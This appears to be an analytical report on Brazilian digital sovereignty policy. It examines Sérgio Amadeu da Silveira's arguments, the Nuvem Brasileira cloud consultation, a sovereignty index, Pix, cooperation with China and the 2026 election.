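Silveira is right to worry about losing a service, but he blames the wrong law. Sanctions are a more likely cause. When the US Treasury puts someone on its main sanctions list, US companies generally may not provide that person with services. The ban takes effect without a warrant, and a company that ignores it risks heavy penalties.

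Brazil came close to the problem in July 2025, when the United States sanctioned Alexandre de Moraes, a justice of Brazil's Supreme Federal Court, under its Global Magnitsky programme. Brazilian banks with international business then faced a possible conflict between US requirements and Brazilian law. The sanctions, which the United States lifted in December 2025, applied to Moraes but not to the court. The best-known difficulty was for banks, but a judge also needs email, documents and a case-management system, and a US supplier of any of these would have had to get legal advice on what it could still provide.

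The International Criminal Court in The Hague had already faced this problem. The United States sanctioned its chief prosecutor, Karim Khan, in February 2025, and in May the Associated Press reported that he had lost access to his Microsoft email account. Microsoft said it had never stopped or suspended its services to the court. It acknowledged that a sanctioned official had been disconnected and said it had been in contact with the court throughout. The two accounts differ over Microsoft's part in the decision, but both are consistent with one user losing his account while the court kept its service.

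Both cases show that an official whom the US government dislikes can be cut off. Neither shows that the United States would do this to a whole government, which would be far more drastic and would deprive US companies of a large customer. The Government Cloud offers some protection, since an air-gapped system would keep running for a while after its maker withdrew. Serpro would then have to manage without updates, support or spare parts, and would need somewhere to move its systems before they failed.

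### Tax breaks for data centres and "competitive" sovereignty

Silveira was annoyed that the Finance Ministry planned to put public money into attracting foreign data centres when the government had no matching plan to build data centres for public data or for the universities. He argued in August 2025 that large investors already wanted to come to Brazil for its renewable energy and plentiful water.

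The government enacted the plan the following month as Redata, a special tax regime that suspended federal taxes on data-centre equipment. In return, companies had to meet environmental conditions, invest in Brazilian research and offer at least 10% of their capacity to the domestic market. The 10% requirement gives some support to Silveira's fear that Brazil would supply the electricity and water for other people's computing. But he offers no figures to show that the investors would have come without the tax break. The government argued that high taxes on imported equipment were sending Brazilian demand to data centres abroad.

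Redata began as a provisional measure, which has the force of law immediately but expires unless Congress approves it in time. It lapsed in February 2026. That month the Chamber of Deputies passed a bill to recreate it, but the bill still needed the Senate's approval.

Silveira contrasts Brazil with China, which he says lets foreign companies set up in the country but does not let them take data out. This overstates the Chinese rules, which allow many transfers and require a security review for the more sensitive ones. Brazil could impose similar conditions on foreign data centres without giving up the investment. These conditions would govern where the data go, but foreign companies would still control the technology.

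ABES, the software association that advocates "competitive" digital sovereignty, sees this as less of a problem. Silveira recalls that ABES used to oppose policies favouring open software. In his view, it now gives Brazil the role of handing over its population's data and writing applications that make Big Tech's platforms more useful.

Big Tech companies belong to ABES, which is a good reason to read its proposals with suspicion but does not refute them. A small firm in Recife can sell to customers around the world by building on AWS, and it might wait years for a national platform as good. Whether that counts as sovereignty depends on what the firm could do if Amazon doubled its prices. It could move to another provider, at some cost, if it had used open standards, but it would have to pay the higher prices if it had built everything on services that only Amazon offers. ABES's position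 is therefore more defensible for a company that can accept that risk than for the system that pays the country's pensions.

### Nuvem Brasileira

The government accepts much of Silveira's criticism in its next project. In August 2026 the Ministry of Management, Serpro, the industrial development agency ABDI and the development bank BNDES published a consultation booklet, *Caderno de Apoio da Escuta de Mercado sobre Solução de Nuvem Brasileira* (2026). In it, they concede that today's government clouds deal mainly with where data are and who operates the machines. Under the new plan, people and institutions in Brazil would also have to be able to develop and maintain the cloud software itself, not just have the right to read its source code.

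Under the plan, the public operator would hold the encryption keys for the most critical data in special hardware in Brazil, and foreign suppliers could neither manage nor see them. Suppliers would also have no permanent remote access to the working system. Most of the software that the booklet lists as reference points is free or open, including Linux and OpenStack, a set of programs for running a cloud. Silveira complains that Big Tech built its clouds on free software and kept the profits. The state would be drawing on the same shared software.

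Serpro also wants a "disconnection test". Engineers would install a candidate platform in a laboratory, cut its outside connection and check whether users could still log in, store files, run databases and restore backups. Gildomiro Bairros, a Serpro software engineer, said a cloud is not sovereign if its management console sits outside the national data centre or if it needs an international connection to run. AWS Outposts, which Serpro already uses in the Government Cloud, would probably not meet that standard.

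But the plan would not replace Big Tech. Queiroz (2026) reports in *Governo troca autossuficiência por controle de dependências na Nuvem Brasileira* that Felipe Guth, an adviser at the ministry, said the government would keep buying commercial clouds and did not intend to break with foreign providers. The project covers only software, so most chips and servers would still come from abroad. Silveira does not expect to replace Big Tech at once and could accept this as a first stage. ABES could tolerate it too, as long as the government keeps buying from its members.

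In September 2026 Nuvem Brasileira was still a market consultation, with no commitment to sign a contract. The organisers held the first session on Microsoft Teams. Andrea Fatala of Magalu Cloud, a Brazilian provider, asked why the organisers had set no minimum level of technological sovereignty. They answered that they were still working it out, because a high minimum might eliminate every supplier and a low one would achieve little.

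## His sovereignty index and his proposals

The organisers of Nuvem Brasileira could not yet say how much sovereignty was enough. In a 2025 article, Silveira and Jeff Xiong of East China Normal University in Shanghai tried to make it measurable with a digital sovereignty index. The index covers data, infrastructure, governance and capacity, with four indicators for each area. A country gets a level from 1 to 5 on each indicator.

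At level 1, a country does not yet treat independence in that field as a concern. At level 2 it has begun to discuss it and act, and at level 3 it has made some progress but still depends heavily on others. A level 4 country could quickly become fully independent if it had to, and a level 5 country has little or no foreign dependence. Brazil's scores are as follows.

| Area | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 | Mean |
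|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data | Domestic storage; cross-border transfers; data as capital | None | Data-protection law | 1.5 |
| Infrastructure | Basic software | Basic hardware; application software | Information security | 2.0 |
| Governance | None | Leadership in technology standards; leadership in rules of conduct | Making digital laws; enforcing them | 2.5 |
| Capacity | None | Advanced research; coordination with national strategy | University training; industrial engineering | 2.5 |

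Silveira and Xiong give only the levels. The means are simple averages calculated for this report, and they assume that every step on the scale is the same size. The mean across all 16 indicators is about 2.1. No indicator reaches level 4, so Silveira and Xiong conclude that Brazil could not quickly learn to do without technology it does not control.

### How the authors chose the levels

Silveira and Xiong assign each level by judgement after a short discussion of the evidence. They present the scores for data-protection law and information security as hypotheses.

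Their score for cross-border transfers shows how much depends on that judgement. The LGPD lets personal data leave Brazil only with adequate protection. For example, the data protection authority can approve the destination country, or the parties can sign standard contract clauses, which the authority published in August 2024. Silveira and Xiong say this legislation could have put Brazil between levels 2 and 3, but they lower the score to 1 because they find the rules extremely permissive. Level 1 does not fit their own definition, because a country that has regulated data transfers has clearly treated them as a concern, however permissive its rules are.

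Silveira and Xiong moved Brazil back from level 2 to level 1 for basic software, which includes operating systems, databases and cloud platforms. In the 1980s the Brazilian company Cobra wrote an operating system, SOX, for minicomputers made in the country. As part of its free software policy, Lula's first government sold affordable computers that ran Linux. Silveira and Xiong say that governments gradually abandoned the free software projects after Rousseff's removal in 2016, and they found no recent policy or debate that suggested a revival.

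That score is already out of date. The government is now consulting on Nuvem Brasileira, and science ministry officials have published a discussion paper, Miguel, Valadares and Emediato (2026), in *Soberania Digital no Brasil*. Level 2 on the index means discussion and first steps. The score for domestic storage was doubtful from the start, because federal bodies already had to keep their cloud data in Brazil. These three scores are the easiest to dispute, but raising each by one level would lift the overall mean only to 2.3, so the main conclusion drawn from the index does not depend on them.

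Silveira and Xiong's comparison with other countries is weaker. A chart places the United States at the top and China high on every indicator, but the article explains those scores in only two paragraphs. The only noticeable US shortcoming it describes is that the public gets too little of the value of data. Yet US companies depend on factories in Taiwan for most of their advanced AI chips, and Silveira and Xiong count reliance on foreign chip factories against Brazil.

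The index also leaves out half of Silveira's definition of digital sovereignty. None of its 16 indicators measures whether communities have a say in technology, so it is better read as a measure of national independence. China can score well although its citizens have little power over what the state does with their data.

### From free licences to public data centres

When Silveira led the federal free software committee in 2003, he hoped licences would give Brazil more control over its computers. He explains in an interview with the Institute of Network Cultures why the licences were not enough. Smartphones came with software that few owners could replace. Google built Android on Linux but kept control of it. Then governments and companies moved their systems to the cloud, where most of Amazon's infrastructure and much of Microsoft's also run on Linux.

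Linux's licence requires anyone who distributes a modified copy to share the changed source code. This left a gap that helped cloud companies. They can modify the program, run it on their own servers and sell access to it without distributing a copy, so they don't have to share their changes. Their customers use free software but cannot see or change the version they use. Silveira concludes that it is "necessary to liberate free software from big techs", which in practice means that the public must control some of the machines as well as the code.

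Silveira's main proposal is a federated infrastructure, in which different institutions run separate data centres under shared rules. He would start with the universities. A university in the Amazon, for example, could keep its research data on its own campus, store a backup in São Paulo and use computing power from Recife in a busy week. No single institution would control everything, which fits Silveira's wish for communities to share in sovereignty. However, each site needs skilled staff, and the weakest site can put shared data at risk.

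The idea was already in a letter that Brazilian researchers and activists delivered to Lula on 16 August 2022, during his election campaign. *Digital Sovereignty*, an article on a European University Institute blog, describes the letter's nine-point programme, which included local data centres, AI research and chip development. Silveira (2023) says about 600 people were behind the letter and highlights four of its proposals. Universities would store their data on a federated network and build tools for AI on it. States, cities, public universities and non-governmental organisations would set up further data centres, and the science ministry would hire teams to explore new technologies. A year after the letter, Silveira complained that the federal government had adopted none of the proposals. He promoted the letter, but his article does not say who wrote it.

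Silveira also wants the state companies Serpro and Dataprev to build technology again. He and Xiong think the companies stagnated because neoliberals wanted to privatise them, while nationalists who wanted to keep them had no innovative projects. Silveira says a new management policy could reverse this. He does not explain how Serpro would replace the income it earns from reselling foreign services, or what ministries would use while its engineers worked on alternatives.

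Public purchasing could help with the second problem. A Brazilian company has little reason to build a cloud service that no ministry has promised to buy, and a ministry cannot move its files to a service that does not exist. If a ministry committed to buying a service that passed agreed tests, both would have a reason to start. Silveira calls for the state to use its purchasing power for digital sovereignty but does not say what the purchasing contracts should require.

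Silveira accepts that the government cannot replace Big Tech at once and should build sovereign infrastructure gradually. In 2023 he conceded that the cloud was cheaper. But he compares today's reluctance to build with the opposition to Brazil's national steel company, when some of the ruling class preferred to keep exporting ore and importing steel at ten times the price.

The comparison shows that such a policy can succeed, but Brazil's record in computing is less encouraging. Silveira and Xiong blame the end of SOX partly on US opposition and partly on the military's mistakes. They also report that a 2002 plan to develop a semiconductor industry fell short of expectations. Ginga, software that two Brazilian universities developed for digital television, won international recognition but lost importance as people moved to the internet. A new public cloud could fail in any of these ways,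 even if officials believed in it.

Silveira gives no budget for the university network, but one email contract gives a rough sense of scale. The Federal Institute of Ceará paid Serpro 11,000 reais a month for email. If each of the 128 higher-education domains that used Google or Microsoft in April 2024 paid the same, the total would be about 17 million reais a year. Large universities would probably pay several times more than the institute did, and the estimate excludes research storage and AI chips. Still, it suggests that cost alone need not prevent a public email service, which would be a sensible first project. Making the service good enough to keep staff and students from going back to Gmail would be harder.

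### Pix as a model

Silveira's best example of public digital infrastructure is Pix, which the central bank launched in 2020. People use it through their bank's app to send money within seconds at any hour. He thinks it is now too widely used for anyone to undo.

Silveira hypothesizes that the banks accepted Pix, although it threatened their income from transfer fees, because they feared WhatsApp more. More than 90% of Brazilians use WhatsApp, he says, partly because its owner, then called Facebook, arranged with phone companies not to count it against prepaid customers' data. Small businesses already dealt with their customers there, so a payment service inside the app could have taken over much of the market. The timing supports only a limited version of this hypothesis. Competition from WhatsApp may have made the banks more willing to cooperate, but Pix was already well under way when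 WhatsApp introduced payments in Brazil, as the central bank had announced it by name four months earlier, in February 2020.

Pix could reach most account holders from the start because the central bank regulates the banks and required the largest to take part. A public cloud would lack that advantage. Pix also has a narrow task, moving money under one set of rules, while a commercial cloud offers hundreds of services that customers combine in different ways. The government could require federal universities to use public email, much as Rousseff's 2013 decree did, but it could not make a public cloud match Amazon's full range of services by ordering it to.

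Pix also did not require Brazil to replace the underlying technology. Nubank, one of the country's largest banks, runs on Amazon's cloud, and its customers use Pix like everyone else. Pix is therefore better evidence for building a series of well-chosen public services than for seeking complete technological independence.

### Technodiversity in practice

Silveira wants Brazil to develop its own kinds of technology rather than simply build a copy of Silicon Valley. He draws on the philosopher Yuk Hui's idea of technodiversity, which holds that different cultures can develop different technologies and that no single path is universal. In his 2025 article in *Diálogos multilaterais*, Silveira applies this idea to AI, calling for statistical models that work without enormous databases, systems designed around local needs, and data stores with a low environmental impact.

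He mentions federated learning as one method. Suppose ten public hospitals want a model that detects a disease in X-rays. Normally they would send all their images to one data centre. With federated learning, each hospital keeps its images, trains a copy of the model on them, and sends only the changes to the model's internal numbers to a coordinator. The coordinator averages the changes and returns an improved model, and the hospitals repeat the process until the model works well.

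Federated learning would suit Brazil's public health system, some of whose data, according to Silveira, sat on Amazon's cloud until mid-2025. An attacker can still sometimes work out details of the original data from the model changes that hospitals share, and the hospitals would have to trust whoever ran the coordinating computer. The method also spreads the computing over more places without necessarily reducing the total.

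Smaller models are cheaper to run and good enough for many public tasks, such as sorting requests or searching a court's files. They depend on Big Tech's methods more than Silveira suggests, since developers often use a large model to train a small one. The industry has also moved towards larger systems, although he writes that the time of the universal "megamachine" is over. By late 2026 the largest AI data centre draws close to a gigawatt, roughly the output of a nuclear reactor, and training a leading model costs far more than the $63 million he quoted for GPT-4. Brazil would struggle to compete at that level. This makes his warning about concentrated power more urgent, but it also means a country relying only on small models would give up some of the most useful things AI can do.

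Chinese companies have made the choice less stark. They publish the best open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, and these are only months behind the best US systems. A Brazilian university could run one on its own machines, adapt it to Portuguese legal or medical language and keep all the data on campus. The developer could not switch it off. This would greatly help Silveira's federated network, because running a large model takes far fewer chips than training one.

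But open weights give less control than free software does. Developers usually don't release the training data, so the university cannot rebuild the model or fully examine what went into it. It also has no guarantee that the company will publish the next version. Silveira acknowledges that DeepSeek, the Chinese company he cites for its low training costs, still needed huge databases and many specialised chips. A downloaded model would let Brazil use the results of the megamachine without depending on its owner every day, but someone else would still have to build the model.

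The cultural side of technodiversity is harder to test. Silveira's most concrete examples are community projects such as Rede Mocambos, which used free software to build a network connecting quilombos, communities descended from people who escaped slavery. São Paulo also once had 400 public internet centres in its poorer districts, all running free software. These projects changed who controlled the technology and whom it served, but they do not show that another culture produced a different kind of computing.

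Silveira concedes that dialogue between different systems of knowledge won't solve every problem and may fail when powerful countries want to dominate others' resources. He also warns that respect for cultural difference could turn into uncritical acceptance of authoritarian systems, a danger relevant to the partner he recommends.

### Cooperation with China and the neighbours

Silveira and Xiong end their article by calling for deeper cooperation with China, which they think could strengthen Brazil's research and engineering and reduce its dependence on US infrastructure. They point out that China's information technology industry was less developed than Brazil's in the 1980s. They believe China caught up because the state consistently pursued independence for more than three decades.

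Brazil cannot easily repeat this. According to the article, Brazil spent slightly more per person on information and communication technology than China did, $449 against $419. But China has more than six times as many people, so its companies had a much larger home market. The authors acknowledge that the size of Brazil's market makes it difficult to build a large national industry.

Cooperation with China could reduce Brazil's dependence or just shift it, depending on what Brazil gets. Buying more from Huawei would mostly shift it. Huawei already supplies part of the Government Cloud, but that would help Brazil through a US cut-off only if engineers could move the affected systems to Huawei's part. If some ministries are tied to Huawei and others to a US company, Brazil depends on both. Cooperation would not end the shortage of advanced chips either, because US export controls restrict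 China's own supply.

Joint development could do more. Under a 1988 agreement, Brazil and China have built Earth-observation satellites together, and Brazil's share of the work has risen from 30% to half. In 2021 Brazil launched Amazonia-1, the first such satellite it had designed, assembled and tested itself. A similar agreement on cloud software or chip design could give Brazil engineers who can continue the work alone. Silveira and Xiong do not set out the terms of any agreement, but they say the fundamental solution lies in education, engineering and capable state companies at home.

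Silveira also hopes for cooperation through BRICS, a group of large emerging economies that includes Brazil, Russia, India, China and South Africa. Its members share an interest in relying less on the United States, but India and China are rivals, and Silveira names no common project for them. For the universities, cooperation within South America looks more practical. Uruguay's institutions mostly run their own email, so Brazilian ones could learn from a neighbour with fewer resources. Silveira wants national governments and other public bodies across the region to develop systems together. He admits that politics is an obstacle, above all in Argentina, where he says Javier Milei's government is destroying public infrastructure.

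### The ten-point programme and Lula's re-election

On 26 August 2026 the Rede pela Soberania Digital, a Brazilian network of activists and organisations, launched the Decálogo, ten commitments for election candidates. The network's *Propostas para Soberania Digital* (2026) calls for public and community data centres, stronger state technology companies and free software as the rule in public purchasing. It would also forbid public universities from replacing their own systems with "free" platforms that capture the academic community's data. These proposals resemble Silveira's, but the document names no individual authors, so the resemblance does not show that he wrote it.

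The Decálogo is more specific than Silveira about how to check progress. The network wants governments to publish annual targets for moving critical data to public or national infrastructure, and to report the percentage already under national jurisdiction and control. Auditors could measure that percentage once the government had defined "critical", whereas two experts could easily disagree about whether Brazil deserves level 1 or level 2 on Silveira's index. A national council would also monitor technology contracts and publish a yearly report on the state's dependence.

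The commitments also cover more of daily life, including internet access in poor and rural areas, limits on automated dismissal of workers, and a moratorium on police use of facial recognition. The network warns that digital sovereignty without popular participation is "just a change of owner", a danger that Silveira and Xiong's index would not detect.

Queiroz (2026), in *Decálogo leva à eleição proposta para reduzir dependência tecnológica do Brasil*, identifies the programme's main weakness, which is that the network demands budgets and deadlines from politicians but does not cost most of its own proposals. It gives no estimate for the public clouds, data centres or university systems, and does not clearly say where the money would come from. The same objection applies to Silveira.

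Some candidates took up the ideas anyway. José Dirceu, a former minister who was running for Congress, proposed a federation of public data centres to serve government bodies, universities and research institutes. It would involve Serpro, Dataprev and Telebras, the state telecommunications company. Queiroz thought Lula was closest to the Decálogo among the main presidential candidates, but the network wanted firmer commitments from him.

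Lula won the run-off on 25 October with 51.78% of the valid votes to Flávio Bolsonaro's 48.22%, according to Xinhua's *Lula re-elected Brazilian president in runoff* (2026). PBS News' *Incumbent Lula is declared winner of Brazil's election as Bolsonaro rejects results* (2026) reported that Bolsonaro refused to concede and asked for the result to be annulled. Lula's new term is due to begin on 5 January 2027.

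Lula's victory improves the prospects of Nuvem Brasileira, which his government started, and means the project will not go through a change of president before any contract is signed. It does not commit him to the Decálogo, and he still faces opposition in Congress. Bitencourt (2026), in *Soberania digital vai muito além da agenda regulatória*, recalls that the opposition blocked a bill to regulate online platforms in the first year of Lula's current term. The proposed national plan for digital sovereignty would also have to pass through Congress.

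Other measures depend more on Lula himself. He could make free software the rule for the federal administration by decree, as Silveira urged him to do more than twenty years ago.
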